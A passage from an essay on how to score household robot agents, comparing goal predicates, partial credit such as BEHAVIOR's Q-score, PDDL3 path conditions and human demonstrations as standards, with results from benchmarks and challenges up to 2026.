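BEHAVIOR's rule would score some attempts at this task differently from ALFRED's. If the goal is "there exists a slice that is hot and on a counter", each slice gives a grounding with two literals. A cold slice on the counter scores 0.5, as in ALFRED. But if the agent leaves one hot slice in the microwave and puts a different, cold slice on the counter, it scores 3 out of 4 under ALFRED's conditions, while its Q-score stays at 0.5 because no single slice meets both requirements.

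The Q-score seems better here, since the second slice has brought the agent no closer to serving a hot one. But ALFRED's list gives credit for slicing the potato, which is progress that the two-literal formula doesn't count. Partial scores therefore depend on how the author divides up the goal, even when two authors agree on what counts as finished.

Separate conditions also help developers find out what went wrong. Larchenko and colleagues let their GPT-6 Astra agent practise with feedback on which goal conditions held. It could save the scene before a difficult part, try that part, check whether the condition had become true, and restore the scene if it hadn't. In exploratory experiments, they could also turn nearly every failure of their trained network into a recovery task of 15 to 30 seconds with a checkable goal, such as making one condition true. The agent solved all the recovery tasks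 they tested. It didn't have to repeat a person's movements for any of this, although it consulted demonstrations when stuck.

### Results from the BEHAVIOR Challenge

In 2021, household chores were far beyond the methods that Srivastava and colleagues tried. They used reinforcement learning to train agents on the 12 simplest activities. With realistic movement and sensing, the agents satisfied no goal conditions. Even agents that started one second away from a finished task mostly failed to finish it. Agents consistently completed two of the activities, but only when the researchers gave them full knowledge of the scene and ready-made actions that always worked.

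The winner of the first BEHAVIOR Challenge, in 2025, had a mean Q-score of 0.260 and fully completed 12.4% of its attempts on the held-out test of 50 tasks. The 2026 Challenge doubled the number of tasks to 100 and again ranked teams by mean Q-score.

He and colleagues, whose team IF1001 came second, report the official results for the top six teams on the private test, which had 20 versions of each task. The last column below is the mean Q-score minus the rate of full success. Because a full success scores exactly 1, this difference is the part of the score that came from unfinished attempts.

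| Team | Mean Q-score | Full success | Contribution of partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The North Star | 0.683 | 48.2% | 0.201 |
| IF1001 | 0.615 | 41.2% | 0.203 |
| Cyber | 0.596 | 39.6% | 0.200 |
| Anyverse | 0.498 | 32.0% | 0.178 |
| Autolab | 0.495 | 30.9% | 0.186 |
| XYRobot | 0.484 | 28.9% | 0.195 |

Partial credit contributes almost the same amount to every team's score. The North Star leads XYRobot by 0.199, and 0.193 of that comes from finishing more tasks. The top six teams rank in the same order whether they are scored with partial credit or only on finished tasks, so partial credit did not move any of them up.

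Partial credit mattered much more in 2025. According to the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard*, the second-placed team fully completed 11.4% of its held-out attempts and the third-placed team 10.8%. With 500 attempts each, that is 57 against 54, too close to say which policy was better. Their Q-scores, which include partial credit, were further apart, at 0.251 and 0.159. The organisers defend the Q-score as a smoother and more reliable way to compare policies than a pass or fail. These two results support them, because nearly nine in ten attempts failed and most of the information about the policies is in how much of the task those attempts completed.

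Results on the public versions of the tasks warrant more caution. Larchenko and colleagues' system, which placed ninth, had a public Q-score of 0.446 and completed 27.3% of its attempts. The organisers didn't run it on the private test, which they reserved for the top submissions. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which describes the Anyverse entry, reports a Q-score of 0.641 and a full success rate of 45.4% on the public tasks, against 0.498 and 32.05% on the private test. The paper attributes the drop to a memory limit that forced the team to replace the language model coordinating the robot with a much smaller one. But the public figures also came from records selected from several batches of evaluation, which may have inflated them.

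He and colleagues show how much selecting the best attempts can raise a score. Three complete runs of their system on the public versions of the tasks averaged 0.613, with 40.9% full success. When they took the best result from any of their past evaluations for each version of each task, the figures rose to 0.891 and 79.5%, which they present as an optimistic upper bound. The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) forbids entrants from assembling a submission this way, and replaces public scores with private ones wherever it has both. A precise goal predicate doesn't prevent this inflation, because each selected attempt did reach the state that earned its score.

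### When a high score is worth little

The obvious objection to partial credit is that it can reward a nearly useless result. ALFRED, for example, gives half marks for a cold slice of potato on the counter when the user wanted a hot one.

Shridhar and colleagues' experiments give some support to this worry. They trained one model without the task instructions. In unfamiliar rooms, it still satisfied 6.6% of goal conditions on the test set by acting on objects it recognised from training, compared with 7.1% for the same kind of model with instructions. The gap was larger in familiar rooms, at 5.0% against 7.4%. People given the same instructions in unfamiliar rooms satisfied 94.5%. A partial score of a few per cent may therefore reflect actions learned in training that happen to overlap with the goal.

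A robot can also get partial credit on some goals by doing nothing. In the lunch example, the basket starts on the worktop, where the goal requires it to end up. One of the four literals is already true, so a robot that never moves scores 0.25. For the hors d'oeuvres, the matching grounding has eight literals. Four of them require that certain food *not* be on a certain tray, and all four are true while the food is still in the oven and the fridge, so the idle robot scores 0.5 by Srivastava and colleagues' formula.

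Counting only the literals that were false at the start would give the idle robot a score of 0 on both tasks. But the condition on the basket is meant to stop the robot from packing the lunch and leaving it on the floor. Under the revised count, a robot that did this would miss full success but keep all its partial credit. Under the original count, a robot that lifts the basket down, drops it and gives up scores 0, less than if it had done nothing. Neither rule is clearly right, and the choice depends on whether the score should measure progress or the state of the kitchen.

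The results for the Anyverse entry show that stronger agents have this problem too. On the public set, the system averaged a Q-score of 0.8375 on a food-storage task but completed it only once in ten attempts. It averaged 0.65 on assembling gift baskets and never completed the task. Of the 12 tasks it never completed, ten had a Q-score above zero.

Whether these scores are misleading depends on the task. If food storage went completely right once, the other nine attempts averaged about 0.82. Someone who comes home to find most of the shopping put away is better off than if the robot had done nothing, because they only have to put away the rest. The same is true of a mostly packed lunch. It isn't true of the potato, which is only useful if it is both hot and in the right place. The Q-score counts literals equally, whether or not the parts of a goal are useful separately.

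Partial credit can also be too harsh, because the formula counts the conditions that are true and doesn't measure how close the robot came to meeting the others. Larchenko and colleagues tested their network on attaching a camera to a tripod and on making cabinet doors. It scored 0 every time, with or without help from a language model, and they note that these tasks give no credit for a part that is almost attached. A robot that holds the camera a millimetre from its mount scores no better than one that can't find the camera.

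An author could give each condition a weight, so that heating the potato and bringing it to the counter earned nothing separately. But someone would have to choose the weights for every task, and reasonable people might choose differently. The BEHAVIOR Challenge instead publishes the rate of full success alongside the Q-score. The success rate is more useful for deciding whether to trust a robot with the gift baskets, while the Q-score is more useful to a developer whose robot hasn't finished one yet.

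The goal predicate has its clearest advantage over resemblance when an attempt fully succeeds. Partial credit can be too high or too low, but an attempt that satisfies every literal in a grounding has reached a state that the goal's author declared acceptable. A perfect match with a demonstration gives that assurance only if the demonstrator succeeded and the same actions work from the robot's own starting state. But the assurance covers only what the author thought to write down. BEHAVIOR separately measures how much the robot disturbs the rest of the house, but that measure doesn't affect whether an attempt counts as a success.

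## The case for scoring the end state plus conditions on the way there

If a goal predicate requires coffee in the cup and a dry counter, a robot that floods the counter while making the coffee and then mops up will still pass. Ruling out the flood requires a condition on what happens along the way.

The third position adds conditions on the robot's path to the goal predicate, but only where the task requires a particular order of steps or conduct. The robot can still choose which cup to use and how to fill it.

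### Conditions on a whole run

A goal predicate is true or false of one state, while a path condition is true or false of a run, the sequence of states S₀, S₁, ..., Sₙ from the start of an attempt to its end. *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2005) added operators for writing path conditions to PDDL for a planning competition. Before that, a plan was valid if its goal held in Sₙ. In PDDL3, a plan is valid if the whole sequence satisfies the goal, although a goal that uses none of the new operators still refers only to Sₙ.

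These are the main operators, with φ and ψ standing for statements about a single state:

| Operator | True of a run if |
|---|---|
| at end φ | φ is true in Sₙ |
| always φ | φ is true in every state, including S₀ |
| sometime φ | φ is true in at least one state |
| at-most-once φ | φ is true during at most one unbroken stretch |
| sometime-before φ ψ | whenever φ is true, ψ was true in some earlier state |
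| sometime-after φ ψ | whenever φ is true, ψ is true then or later |

For the coffee task, an author might want the counter to stay dry and a cup to be under the spout before the machine goes on. With illustrative predicate names, these conditions are:

(always (not (wet counter)))

(sometime-before (on machine) (exists (?c - cup) (under-spout ?c)))

The robot that flooded the counter breaks the dry-counter condition, because mopping doesn't change the earlier states. Plan B, which forgets the cup, breaks the cup condition and also misses the goal. Plan A and the demonstrated procedure R meet both conditions and the goal. But a robot that never moves also meets both conditions, since the counter stays dry and the machine never goes on, so the scoring still needs the goal predicate.

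The cup condition is also weaker than it looks, because it only requires a cup under the spout at some earlier moment. A robot could place the cup, take it away, start the machine and still meet the condition. A stricter version would be "always, if the machine is on, a cup is under the spout". But if the machine stays on after brewing, a robot would fail this version by taking the coffee to someone.

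The PDDL3 operators are shorthand for some formulas of linear temporal logic over finite traces, a logic for describing finite sequences of states. This logic has operators such as "until", and its formulas can be nested. Gerevini and Long show that sometime-before can be rewritten with a weak form of "until". In the cup example, the machine must stay off with no cup at the spout until a state in which a cup is there and the machine is still off, or to the end if no such state comes.

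All these conditions describe states. *Planning with Qualitative Action-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL* instead puts conditions on actions, such as refuelling a truck before driving it, which is often closer to how people talk. "Open the machine before inserting the capsule" describes two actions, but in PDDL3 it has to be rewritten as "the machine was open at some point before it was loaded".

### Eight ways to make coffee

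In the partial order for the coffee task, the last two actions have to be switching on and then waiting. Among the first four, opening and taking can come in either order, with inserting somewhere after both. That gives two sequences of three actions, and the cup can go into either of them at any of four points, so there are 2 × 4 = 8 valid orders:

| Cup placed | Opening before taking | Taking before opening |
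|---|---|---|
| first | cup, open, take, insert | cup, take, open, insert (Plan A) |
| second | open, cup, take, insert | take, cup, open, insert |
| third | open, take, cup, insert | take, open, cup, insert |
| fourth | open, take, insert, cup (R) | take, open, insert, cup |

A demonstration shows one of the eight valid orders. Six actions form 15 pairs, and R puts one action of each pair before the other. Eleven of those orderings are required. The other four are only how the person happened to do the task. They opened the machine before taking the capsule, and they opened the machine, took the capsule and inserted it before placing the cup. R does not mark these four orderings as optional.

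A scorer who uses the partial order accepts all eight sequences equally. Extra actions don't lower the score either, so a robot that also wipes the counter keeps its full score, whereas it would lose points under most of the resemblance measures.

In Ego2World's simulated kitchen, however, adding the cup condition would change very little, because brewing there already requires a cup under the spout. A real machine will pour without one, so a robot could switch it on, notice coffee running into the drip tray and then push a cup under the stream. That robot would satisfy the goal predicate but break the cup condition. In general, a path condition affects which robots pass only if a robot can break it and still reach the goal. Gerevini and Long describe such conditions when they discuss safety and operating rules that are "not physical limitations" but that every valid plan must respect.

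### What the state remembers

An author can often turn a path condition into a condition on the end state by recording in the state what happened along the way. *ONTOPLAN* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) does this for household robots because its planner doesn't support PDDL3's path conditions. It adds a flag to the state for each "always" condition. Any action that breaks the condition sets the flag, and the planner has to find a plan that never sets it. In the coffee task, the flag might record that the counter has been wet, and mopping wouldn't clear it.

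The difference between the second and third positions depends partly on what the world state includes. In one of Nam and colleagues' tasks, the robot must take a T-shirt from a bed, wash it in the washer and put it back on the bed. The T-shirt ends up where it started, so a robot that did nothing would meet a goal that specified only the T-shirt's position. They therefore also require that the T-shirt is in the washer at some point while the washer is on. If the simulator tracked whether clothes were clean, a goal of "clean and on the bed" would largely replace this condition, although a robot could also meet that goal by washing the T-shirt by hand.

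Sometimes the history matters because the end state doesn't show whether an agent succeeded through knowledge or luck. In one task from *LIBERO-Agent* (Diao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a robot has to find the heaviest of three identical-looking mugs and put it in a green bin. An agent that picks a mug at random will be right a third of the time, so the evaluator also requires evidence that the robot grasped and lifted all three. This seems necessary, because an agent can't tell which mug is heaviest after lifting only one or two unless it already knows something about the weights.

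### Conditions in current benchmarks

Nam and colleagues wrote checks for 150 general tasks using "at end", "always" and "sometime". Only six of the tasks also have a check on which of two states comes about first. The researchers chose the tasks themselves, so we can't infer how often order matters in real homes, but the result does show that a varied set of household requests can need very few explicit ordering rules.

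One reason to score both is that a "sometime" condition and an "at end" condition can together imply an order. *EMBODIEDEVAL* (Cheng, Tu et al., 2025) includes a task in which someone asks the agent to check the kitchen for extra cups and return with the answer. The *agent_pass* predicate becomes true once the agent has passed the kitchen doorway, *agent_at* requires the agent to be back in front of the person at the end, and a third predicate checks the answer. An agent that meets the first two must have gone to the kitchen before coming back, although neither predicate specifies an order.

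None of the benchmark's seven types of predicate directly specifies the order of actions. That could matter for another of its tasks, in which the agent takes an egg from the fridge, washes it and cracks it into a pan. Predicates that record only whether each action has succeeded can't distinguish the right order from a wrong one, so the scorer has to rely on the simulator to make the wrong order impossible. The conditions at least don't seem too strict for ordinary behaviour, since people unfamiliar with the tasks succeeded in 97.26% of them.

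LIBERO-Agent includes both free and fixed orders in one test suite. In two cooking tasks, the robot has to put a moka pot and a frying pan on their stoves, turn both stoves on and open the microwave. It can do these in any order, but all five conditions must hold at the end. Other tasks restrict what the robot does along the way. In one, it has to pour tomato sauce exactly twice, and in another, it has to rearrange three bowls without any of them ever touching the table.

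The choice between "sometime" and "at end" affects scores in practice. Diao and colleagues studied the stages that GPT-6 Astra reached but failed in the five hardest long tasks, including the cooking ones. They attributed 52.9% of these failures to interference between stages, where an action for one stage blocks, disturbs or undoes another. Under a "sometime" rule, some of these failures would count as successes.

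In the drawer task, the robot must open and close the top, middle and bottom drawers in that order, then reopen the one that already contains something and put butter in it. Closing it again is optional. The instruction starts with "Open and close all drawers in order to check". "In order" could mean from top to bottom, but the phrase could also mean "so as to check", which doesn't specify a sequence. An agent that read it the second way and started at the bottom would presumably lose credit for violating a condition it hadn't been told about.

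Diao and colleagues' experiment with demonstrations suggests that such misunderstandings may be common. On the five easier long tasks, which include the drawers, showing GPT-6 Astra a video of a successful run raised the share of stages it completed reliably from 50.0% to 93.3%. The researchers suggest that videos clarify the order of the subgoals and the intermediate states. The agent may also have learned how to grip things, and Claude Opus 5 did slightly worse with the video. Still, if an agent needs a demonstration to discover the path conditions, the test partly measures whether the agent can guess what the task's author had in mind.

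Some tasks in *MANIPSCOPE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) require a robot to satisfy predicates in a set order. In one, it must put a box of tea in a basket and then ring a bell while the tea is still there. Without the order, a robot could ring the bell to announce the tea before putting it in the basket. Another task requires a pot to rise more than 6 cm at some point before ending up on a pad. This rules out sliding the pot, which makes sense if someone asked the robot to lift it, but not if they only wanted it on the pad.

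A score on an ordered task also depends on who keeps track of the order. On two of the ManipScope tasks, the trained policies received the instruction for the second stage only after completing the first, while GPT-6 Astra received the whole instruction at the start. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and Motus, one of the trained policies, succeeded in all 10, although GPT-6 Astra did far better across the whole benchmark. The sample is tiny, but the comparison would be unfair even with a larger one because the evaluator kept track of the order for Motus.

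The most general of these designs is in Chang, Chhablani and colleagues (2024), in *PARTNR*, a benchmark of 100,000 tasks for simulated robots working with people. They built their own evaluation system partly because BDDL can't express conditions that change over time. Each scoring program receives the full sequence of states and has up to three parts:

- Propositions state which relations must come about.
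- Dependencies state when to check a proposition.
- Constraints state how the propositions must be satisfied, for example in what order or with which objects.

In one example, someone asks a robot to bring two cups to the kitchen, fill them and take them to the dining table. The propositions are that two cups are in the kitchen, that two are filled and that two are on the table. The robot can use any two cups in the house, but one constraint requires it to use the same two throughout, so it can't fill two and deliver two others. Another constraint requires the cups to be full and on the table at the end, though they only need to be in the kitchen temporarily.

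A second example asks the robot to put the toys away and "after that" set the plants next to each other on the shelf. A constraint requires the toys to be put away first, and a dependency only checks whether the plants are next to each other while they are on the shelf. The order comes from the request, which is better evidence of what someone wants than the order in which a person happened to do the task.

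### When the procedure is the task

The case for fixing the whole order of steps is clearest in laboratory work. *SciHorizon-ELAB* (Qin, Qin and colleagues, 2026) turns written protocols for experiments into simulated robot tasks. Scientists follow protocols to repeat each other's experiments. If someone heats a sample and then adds a reagent when the protocol has those steps in the opposite order, they have run a different experiment, even if the flask looks the same at the end.

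To convert a protocol, one language-model agent extracts its steps, q₁ to qₘ, and the software accepts the result only if the steps keep their original order. A second agent writes a robot program for each step. A third writes a success condition for each step without seeing the program, because otherwise it might just write down whatever the program does. It works only from the protocol's steps and the simulated laboratory, so a robot can grasp and move things in its own way as long as each step has the right outcome.

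Qin and colleagues turned 51 source scenarios into 300 tasks that passed their checks in simulation. They tested three policies on ten of these tasks, and the best had an average success rate of 49.7%.

A protocol is a better source of path conditions than a recording, because its author wrote it as instructions. But people have to write steps in some order even when the order doesn't matter. A protocol might tell a technician to label the tubes and then switch on the heater, when either order would work. Because the software strictly enforces the listed order, it treats these steps as if their order mattered, as it does for the heating and the reagent. A test run in simulation can show that the listed order works, but not that it is necessary. Enforcing that order is probably still the right default for an unfamiliar experiment, since the robot loses little by following the list and the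 person scoring it may not know which steps are safe to swap.

### Habits and hazards

In a kitchen, the same default would undo most of the benefit of a goal predicate. Suppose an author watches R and adds the condition "insert the capsule before placing the cup". Only two of the eight valid orders still pass, and Plan A now fails. If the author also adds "open the machine before taking the capsule", only R's own order passes. Both conditions accurately describe what the person did, but with both in place, the third position amounts to scoring against a demonstration.

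Leaving out a condition causes the opposite problem. Without the requirement to place the cup before switching on, the remaining conditions allow 12 orders, and four of them start the machine with no cup under the spout. The goal predicate will fail a robot that adds the cup after all the coffee has poured out, but it may pass one that adds it halfway through.

An unnecessary condition is easier to find than a missing one. If an unnecessary condition rejects a run that ended well, a developer has a reason to check the recording to see what was wrong, but nobody has a reason to check a run that passed because a condition was missing. That favours adding a condition when the possible harm is serious and leaving it out when the only evidence for it is that one person did the task that way.

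PARTNR suggests that whoever writes scoring programs will make both mistakes. Chang and colleagues had a language model write the programs and found a high error rate, particularly in the propositions and the constraints on order. They corrected 1,000 programs by hand and used them as examples for generating the rest. The model dated from 2023, and current models would probably do much better. But some of the difficulty comes from the requests themselves, as the drawer instruction shows.

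An author who isn't sure about a condition can make it a preference. *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) requires a plan to meet every hard constraint, while breaking a preference only adds a penalty. An author might set a penalty of 10 for wetting the counter and 1 for placing the cup before inserting the capsule. Plan A would then lose 1 point, and the robot that flooded the counter would lose 10. This limits the damage from mistaking a habit for a requirement, but someone has to choose the penalties. If the author makes every ordering in R a preference, Plan A breaks four of the 15, and the score again measures resemblance to R.

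Preferences don't help with hazards that nobody thought of. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that the agent can lose track of side effects while it works on its current step, for example by leaving a refrigerator open. The report proposes judging how useful the outcome is to the person instead of checking for a fixed goal state. A judge might notice the open refrigerator without a rule about it, though the researchers list reliable judging as one of the practical difficulties. A general rule such as "close whatever you open" would cover the refrigerator, but it would be wrong for another of Nam and colleagues' tasks, where someone wants to air the house and asks for the doors to be opened.

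## Are human demonstrations correct enough to serve as a standard?

People often do odd things while carrying out a task, so anyone who turns a recording into scoring rules has to separate what the task required from what the person happened to do. TEACh, a dataset of chores in simulated homes, records two people working together. The commander gives instructions, and the driver controls the simulated robot and can ask questions. For example, a commander might ask for coffee in a clean mug and add that the mugs are in the microwave, and the driver might ask how many cups to make.

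In *Don't Copy the Teacher*, Min, Zhu and colleagues (2022) counted the actions in these recordings that had no apparent connection to the request. The table gives the share of validation demonstrations that contain each kind of action, in rooms that appear in the training data and in rooms that don't.

| What the driver did | Familiar rooms | Unfamiliar rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Put an object down and picked it straight up again | 27.8% | 28.3% |
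| Any pointless object action, including the one above | 30.1% | 30.6% |
| Pointless movement, such as turning right and then left | 23.0% | 21.4% |
| Handled an object unrelated to the task | 16.6% | 13.6% |
| Changed the state of something without any link to the dialogue | 39.0% | 35.6% |

In one recording, the driver picks up a knife, looks up and down, and puts the knife back, although nothing in the dialogue called for it. Min and colleagues accept that some of this behaviour may be useful, since turning on the spot shows the driver more of the room, but they doubt this explains the extreme cases, such as repeatedly picking up and putting down the same object.

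### Two ways to score the same chores

TEACh has two tests. In Execution from Dialogue History (EDH), the agent receives the first part of a recorded session and must continue from there. It succeeds only if it reproduces all the relevant state changes that the human driver made in the next part. In Trajectory from Dialogue (TfD), the agent receives the whole conversation, starts the task from the beginning, and succeeds if it meets the task's goal, regardless of what the driver did.

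Neither test compares lists of actions, but a person's mistakes can still get into a check on states, as they do in EDH. In about 48% of the coffee demonstrations, the driver switched the coffee machine on or off without any link to the dialogue. If the driver left the machine on, an agent that made the coffee and then sensibly turned the machine off would fail. Min and colleagues found such cases even though TEACh had already filtered the EDH tasks to keep only state changes that contribute to the main task.

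Min and colleagues compared three systems. The Episodic Transformer (ET) learned by behaviour cloning to output the driver's low-level actions. FILM has separate modules for mapping the room, interpreting the language and deciding where to search, with fixed code to carry out the plan. Symbiote is also modular, and uses the demonstrations only to learn subgoals such as "pick up the mug". These are their success rates:

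| System | EDH, familiar | EDH, unfamiliar | TfD, familiar | TfD, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ET | 10.2% | 7.8% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Symbiote | 16.1% | 10.1% | not tested | not tested |
| FILM | 14.3% | 10.2% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

In unfamiliar rooms, ET has about three quarters of FILM's success rate on EDH, where the standard is the person's state changes, but only about a sixth on TfD, where the standard is the task's goal. Min and colleagues attribute ET's drop partly to its repeating the drivers' errors. However, TfD also covers the whole task, while EDH covers parts of one, some of them almost fully determined (the robot may only have to put something down). To isolate the effect of the scoring rule, someone would have to score the same attempts both ways.

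The evidence that ET copied mistakes is more direct. ET put an object down and immediately picked it up again in 45.1% of tasks in familiar rooms and 47.1% in unfamiliar ones, while the drivers had done this in about 28% of the demonstrations it learned from. ET also tended to repeat the same pointless action ten or more times. One likely reason is that picking the object up returns the robot to nearly the same situation, where it makes the same choice again. Drivers who did this once presumably had a reason to stop that ET hadn't learned.

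FILM never made this mistake and Symbiote rarely did (4.9% and 2.5%). FILM's zero may be due more to its fixed code than to its grasp of the task. A modular design didn't prevent every kind of error. Symbiote handled unrelated objects in 27.5% and 30.6% of tasks, more often than ET.

These systems are long out of date, but the errors in the recordings would affect the score of any agent tested on EDH today. Newer recordings have faults too. Larchenko and colleagues reviewed their failures in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge and found that the people steering the robot often kept acting after completing the task. Training on these extra actions often led the team's policy to stop before it had met the goal.

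For 2026, they cut each recording at the moment of success. On ten tasks they reviewed in both years, failures they attributed to a wrong sequence of actions fell from 13.0 to 6.7 (an episode with several causes counts fractionally toward each). Other changes to the training may have contributed. An uncut recording continues after the task is done, so someone who used it as a reference procedure would penalize a robot for stopping at that point.

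### People differ in order and pace

Even a recording with no mistakes shows only one way of doing the task. Larchenko and colleagues had 20,000 demonstrations with annotations of the skill in use at each moment, which let them check how well the recordings of a task line up. In 2025, they had divided each recording into 5 to 15 slices of equal length and treated each slice as a stage of the task. Compared with the annotations, the slices were a poor match:

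- On average, only 50% of the frames in a slice belonged to its most common step. By task, the figure ranged from 17% to 82%.
- In 57% of the 1,093 slices, no step covered more than half of the frames.
- The borders between slices were no closer to the real borders between steps than random ones would have been.

Differences in pace explain some of this. Recordings of the same task vary in length by about 20%, so two recordings of an 11-stage task can be about two stages apart at the same point in time. A scorer who compared a robot with a demonstrator at the halfway point would often be comparing different parts of the task.

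The team then aligned each recording's steps with the typical sequence for the task, counting retries and extra steps as part of the current step. They set stage boundaries where the demonstrators agreed and allowed any order within parts that people did in different orders. This replaced the 1,093 slices with 413 stages.

The typical sequence would be a better reference procedure than a recording picked at random, but the task may not require that sequence. If some people place the cup before opening the coffee machine, others place it afterwards, and both groups get coffee, we know that either order works. But if everyone opens the machine first, we don't know whether they had to.

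A benchmark with 200 demonstrations per task can show much more about which steps can be reordered than one with a single video, provided that the demonstrators didn't all learn the same routine. Suppose one person in ten places the cup first. The chance that five recordings from different people all miss this order is 0.9⁵, or 59%, while 200 recordings will almost certainly include it.

Even a step that demonstrators usually include may be unnecessary. In one of Larchenko and colleagues' rollouts, the policy put a rubbish bin down too early, then dropped a can into it, skipping the usual step of picking the bin up again. The can ended up in the right place, but a comparison with the demonstrations would count a missing step.

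Other orderings matter a great deal. If the same policy picks up an object in each gripper before opening the fridge, it could get stuck in front of the closed door, whereas a person might open it with an elbow.

### Different bodies need different procedures

In *Achieving Corresponding Effects on Multiple Robotic Platforms*, Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and colleagues describe the correspondence problem in robot imitation as how to map between the actions, states and effects of a demonstrator and an imitator whose bodies differ. Roughly, a scorer can compare how the two bodies move, what postures they reach, or what they change in their surroundings.

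Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn (2006), in *Action, State and Effect Metrics for Robot Imitation*, consider bodies with different joints and constraints. Alissandrakis and colleagues use a matrix to state which of the demonstrator's joints correspond to which of the imitator's. One joint can correspond to several, or several to one:

target movement of the robot = *C* × movement of the person

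Suppose a person bends the shoulder by 30°, the elbow by 20° and the wrist by 10°, and the robot's arm has only two joints. If *C* matches the shoulder to the robot's first joint and the sum of the elbow and wrist to its second, the target is 30° and 30°. If *C* ignores the wrist, the target is 30° and 20°. Both choices are reasonable, but a robot that matches one target exactly misses the other by 10° at the second joint, and neither target guarantees that the cup will end up under the spout. A scorer who compares effects, such as where the cup went, doesn't need the matrix.

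*H2R-Bench* (Rong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to video generators. A model receives footage of a person's hands doing a task and has to produce a video of a robot doing the same task with either a two-fingered gripper or a dexterous hand. The benchmark doesn't require the robot to copy the person's pose or trajectory, because a gripper and a hand "may solve the task differently". Three AI judges score whether the goal was reached, whether the necessary events occurred (such as grasping or pouring), whether the robot's contact with the objects served the same function as the person's, and whether the video shows the right kind of robot.

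Rong and colleagues tested 11 generators on 120 human videos with both kinds of robot. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average goal score was only 0.002 higher for the hand. The contact score was 0.055 higher for the hand, and all 11 generators showed an advantage for the hand on this measure. This fits the idea that a goal transfers between bodies more easily than a grip does. The evidence is indirect, though, because no robot had to carry anything out, and a robotic hand may simply be easier for a generator to draw over a human one.

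*Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* provides a clearer case, in which a physical robot had to open the drawer of an air fryer, put a banana in the basket and close the drawer. A person would grip the hanging part of the handle from the front, but in that position the robot's arm was so close to its joint limits that it could barely pull. The agent searched through possible motions and found that it could grip a short horizontal part of the handle from above and pull the drawer open 3 cm at a time. A score for resemblance to a person's grip would have penalized the agent for adapting to its own arm.

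Recording a person who steers the robot avoids this mismatch between bodies, but the person and the robot still sense the scene differently. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* describes a two-armed robot putting a flower in a vase. The camera on the arm holding the flower couldn't see the mouth of the vase, so GPT-6 Astra moved the other arm until its camera could. The paper notes that teleoperated recordings rarely include such movements because the operator usually watches the scene directly. Judged against those recordings, moving the second arm would look pointless, but a one-armed robot without that view dropped the flower beside the vase.

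The controls also limit what operators can demonstrate. The system used for the BEHAVIOR demonstrations doesn't let an operator move the robot's four torso joints separately, so many postures that the robot could physically adopt never appear in the recordings. For 2026, Larchenko and colleagues restricted their policy to the operators' postures, and the robot fell over less often. The restriction may have helped training, but it came from the control system, so it isn't evidence that other postures are wrong.

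### Flawed recordings can still teach

In *Habitat-Web*, Ramrakhya, Undersander and colleagues (2022) paid online workers to steer a simulated robot through unfamiliar houses in search of an object such as a chair. Under the rules for agents, which allow 500 steps, the workers failed in 11.1% of the training recordings. Their searches averaged 243 steps, while the shortest path, calculated by software that knew where the object was, averaged 67.

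The researchers then trained one policy on 35,000 of the human searches and another on 114,000 shortest paths, with a similar total number of steps in each set. In houses that neither policy had seen, the one trained on human searches found the object in 31.6% of attempts, compared with 4.4% for the one trained on shortest paths. People, like the agent, don't know where the object is, so they look into rooms and check corners. Shortest paths contain no searching, so a policy can't learn how to search from them.

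With 70,000 human demonstrations, success rose to 35.4%, slightly above the 34.6% of the best reinforcement-learning system in the comparison. These scores all measure the outcome. The recordings themselves would be a strange standard for scoring because they include the detours that made them useful for training. A robot that happened to look in the right room first would do better than the person, but its route would not match the recording.

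More recently, *RoboICL* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested the value of human demonstrations by including zero, one or three of them in the instructions to the same unmodified model. The model, GPT-6 Astra, controlled a real robot arm in three tasks: putting a peg in a hole, folding a towel and building a bridge. The average score, which gives credit for completed stages of the task, rose from 14.45 to 63.33 and then 78.89 out of 100. There were only five trials per task in each condition, but scores on every task rose with each increase in demonstrations.

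In the same study, adding a demonstration to a simulated sorting task lowered the score from 100 to 71. The demonstration itself may not be the cause, because the test covered only five layouts and the demonstration took up space that had held the model's record of its own earlier actions. The towel result is stronger evidence that demonstrations have limits. With three demonstrations, the robot scored 100 on the towel from the recordings and 90 on another, but only 40 on a larger one. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model may have followed the demonstrated motion too closely to adjust to the size.

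*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* found a similar pattern in simulation. On four tasks from a benchmark for humanoid robots, the model's success rate rose from 70.8% to 90.8% when it was given material it had prepared from demonstrations. The benefit shrank as tasks became less like the recorded ones. When the material helped, the model adapted the recorded motions instead of replaying them. In one case, it corrected for a work surface 4 to 5 cm higher or lower than the recorded one.

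Another experiment tested how much an agent benefits from the movements in a recording. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents*, an agent wrote control programs for a humanoid after exploring seven tasks with three demonstrations of each. The programs succeeded in 89.8% of test attempts. When the researchers removed the demonstrators' actions from the recordings, the rate fell to 81.9%, even though they allowed more exploration. It fell by 10.0 to 16.6 percentage points on the four tasks that needed sustained walking or whole-body contact.

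### An agent that practised with recordings

The GPT-6 Astra agent that Larchenko and colleagues built for the BEHAVIOR Challenge used recorded human demonstrations to work out why it was failing. After failing several times at one part of a task during practice, it stepped through two or three demonstrations of that part, compared the person's motion with its own, changed what differed and tried again. When an attempt worked, it wrote down the exact commands and measurements for later use.

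Some of what the agent learned carried over to new layouts. Over the last two days of practice, the team gave it versions of the tasks it hadn't seen and withheld the recordings for its first attempt at each. It succeeded in 8 of those 17 attempts.

It would be a mistake to credit the recordings with the agent's lead over the trained network on its 14 tasks (a mean Q-score of 0.639 against 0.108). The network had learned from the same recordings, all 200 of them for each task, so access to them can't explain why the agent did better. The agent also had other advantages, besides being able to restore scenes and check goal conditions in practice:

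- It could get the three-dimensional position of any point in view from depth images, while the network worked from ordinary ones.
- A separate controller corrected its movements 30 times a second.
- The simulation paused while it was thinking.

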